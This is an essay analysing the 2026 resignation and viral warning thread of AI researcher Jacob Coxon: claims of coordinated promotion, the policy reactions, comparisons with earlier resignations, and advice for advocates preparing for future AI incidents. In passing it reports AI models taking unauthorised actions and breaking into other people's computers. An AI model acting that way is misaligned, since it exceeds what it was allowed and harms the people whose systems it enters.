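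Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argues that this doesn't make his answer to Baier true, since Baier had asked about the publicity as a whole. That criticism is correct if Pirate Wires is right about the firm. A source also told Pirate Wires that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares of MIRI to coincide with Coxon's announcement. That would mean the firm knew about the announcement beforehand, but the claim rests on one unnamed person.

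The funding claims are mostly accurate, but they are weaker evidence of coordination. The newsletter Amuse on X found that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The third grant it cites went to the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the similarly named AI Policy Network. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. Groups with the same donor and the same concern would probably have shared the thread without being told to.

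Some critics went further and suggested that Coxon had joined the industry so that he could later quit and speak out. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described him as a long-time believer in AI doom who entered the big companies and then chose his moment to speak, though Goertzel thought his fear was heartfelt. Coxon did receive a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a Dustin Moskovitz foundation. But a friend told the Hindustan Times that they had tried to talk him out of his line of work because it could be dangerous for the world, and Coxon had carried on. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher". It is much simpler to suppose that he changed his mind, although an infiltrator might have faked all this for three years.

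Critics also complained, correctly, that he had exposed no wrongdoing. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no obvious financial motive.

The newsletter Obsolete answered the charge of orchestration by arguing that if a campaign could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good reason to doubt that the advocates produced the whole audience. They may still have mattered in the first hour, like the person with threshold 1 in Granovetter's crowd, who joins once one other person has. By sharing a stranger's post early, they may have made it visible to people who would share it only after others had.

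### A warning without a demand

Coxon asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" but did not say which ones. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what anyone was supposed to do.

People who already had a proposal responded with it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence five days before the thread, so Sanders only had to connect the warning to the bill. Public Citizen used the resignation to argue for legislation. In its *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, J.B. Branch said that voluntary slowdowns were not enough and that no federal agency was capable of investigating serious AI incidents. A week later, 20 organisations sent the Senate their three shared demands.

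A ban on superintelligence and an agency to investigate accidents are very different laws, and nobody had time to reconcile these proposals that week. Anyone who followed all the coverage might have concluded, more or less correctly, that the experts agreed on the danger but on little else.

### The weeks that followed

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and he published his proposal for pacing on 12 September. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against a broad slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI offered to give outside evaluators access, and six companies signed the voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September.

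Efforts to turn the executives' words into law moved more slowly. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked soon afterwards, left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to write them into law. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* goes point by point through Cimino's reply to the draft's critics and finds it inadequate.

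Politicians reacted faster than they had to any earlier resignation. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". The Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

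On 14 September, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", AP reported. But on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. By then there had been weeks of news about AI accidents, and the companies had made their promises at the White House, so Coxon deserves little credit for the task force.

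Several other developments that people associate with the resignation also began before it. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown a day or two earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal was separately demanding answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* therefore treats Coxon's thread as one of several influences on Washington.

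The earlier pressure had not stopped the race, though. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

Hubinger and Marks wrote their posts in direct response to Coxon, and Sanders cited him in the invitation to the briefing. Amodei's proposal drew on ideas in the July employee statement, but the resignation probably affected when Amodei published it and how many people read it. Coxon seems to have mainly affected timing, by making the chief executives publicly answer, in the same week, a question their staff had been asking since July.

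### Why earlier resignations had less effect

More senior people had given similar warnings. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 with a thread that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, reached roughly one million views in February 2026 after writing that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares these cases and others and argues that the public had changed.

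When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone had a grievance against AI that would make a warning more persuasive. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry were more willing to believe something bad about it. This explanation fits Leike's resignation better than Sharma's, because opinion was turning against data centres in the month Sharma resigned.

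The summer's incidents may account for the rest. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried by the time Coxon struck his. Readers had to imagine the peril Sharma warned of, but when Coxon wrote, they had just spent seven weeks hearing about models that broke into other people's computers.

The messages also differed in clarity. Sharma's letter had footnotes and a plan to study poetry, and PC Gamer mocked its vagueness in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Coxon wrote more directly that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

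Chance may have mattered as much as any of this. Lichtenberg draws on research into information cascades, in which people stop weighing their own evidence and copy those who acted before them. Small differences in who shares a post first, or when, can then determine whether millions see it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related "availability cascade," in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Both processes can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right. Groups that copy his methods also shouldn't expect the same result.

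### The price of visible coordination

Opponents can use any sign of planning to shift attention from the warning to the people behind it. Ten months before Coxon resigned, Sacks had accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). When Thayer published the names of the first sharers, the names fit a story that many conservatives already knew.

Hiding the coordination makes this worse. Companies routinely give a newspaper an exclusive and ask friends to share a post when they launch a product. If Coxon had told Baier that he had made the decision alone but had briefed one newspaper, asked some friends to spread the word and accepted help with interviews, Pirate Wires would have had very little to reveal two weeks later. Instead the coverage turned to whether he had told the truth, which was damaging because his whole contribution was his sincerity.

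Disclosure can also harm the people who helped. Anyone named may face harassment or a subpoena, and a current employee who advised a friend could lose their job. Groups can protect these people and still be open about most of what matters: which organisations knew beforehand, who paid for publicity, and who helped write the text. Opponents will call the coordination a plot anyway, but undecided readers are likely to notice whether the first account holds up.

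Disclosure also helps readers weigh the evidence. Without it, three advocates who share a warning within 15 minutes appear to have become alarmed independently, even if all three read the same message that morning.

### Preparing for the next warning shot

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could change what the public and governments will accept. Some people in the community want to build their strategy around such moments. They argue that broad coalitions are slow and compromise too much, that small gains won't be enough if superintelligence is near, and that only a shock will make drastic measures possible. They would prepare mainly for an AI disaster and secondarily for sudden mass unemployment, which might bring unions and anxious voters into an alliance.

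Preparation on this view means having the plans, the people and the nerve to say early what will sound reasonable only later. In practice, groups could do most of the slow work in advance:

- draft bills and emergency orders for several kinds of accident, so that only the details need filling in;
- decide what each group may say alone, which demands they share, and what would need a joint decision;
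- train spokespeople for different audiences, including some whom conservatives trust;
- name someone to check the facts, and find lawyers for employees who want to speak.

Speed makes a large difference if attention fades quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that public interest in an incident halves every three days. About 79% of the initial interest remains when a group responds after one day, compared with 25% when a coalition needs six days to agree on a text. Early responses are more likely to contain mistakes, so it makes sense to publish agreed demands at once and wait until investigators have reported before judging the cause.

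Deciding early what counts as serious enough for an emergency demand also protects against the unilateralist's curse. Five groups can't hold a careful vote in the two hours after a disclosure, and the most excitable of them will speak first. If they have already agreed on a threshold, that group has a rule to follow and the others have grounds to object if it doesn't.

However, waiting for a disaster is a risky main plan, partly because the first serious one might leave no chance of recovery. The public can also get used to failures that arrive gradually, and impressive advances in AI have often passed without much alarm. A government frightened by an AI-enabled attack might respond with secrecy and a faster military programme instead of a slowdown. Lambert expects a deliberate attack using a freely downloadable model to lead to severe limits on such models, which would please some people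 in AI safety and leave the largest companies free to continue.

Companies will also be better prepared. ContentGrip's account of the resignation is mainly advice to corporate communications staff, and it suggests approving short statements in advance and working out which respected employees would publicly agree with a critic. Coxon's supporters went largely unanswered in the first hours because Anthropic was slow to respond. The next group to try this may face a faster response.

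Safety researchers at different companies also may not act together under pressure. In an online discussion of the last months before superintelligence, someone asked how confident people were that they would coordinate. One person replied "Not confident at all" but saw some reasons for hope: safety researchers know one another and share many beliefs, companies lose less by sharing safety research than by sharing ways to make models more capable, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models.

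Those friendships were enough to spread Coxon's thread, but sharing it took almost no effort or risk. A real emergency could require a researcher to defy an employer or hand over secret test results within hours, and the dismissals at OpenAI have since made even private conversations with outsiders look dangerous. Lack of time may be as big an obstacle. When Sacks attacked the advocacy group Humans First, one of its members urged effective altruists on a forum to fight back harder and asked for suggestions on how to respond, but said he didn't have time that week.
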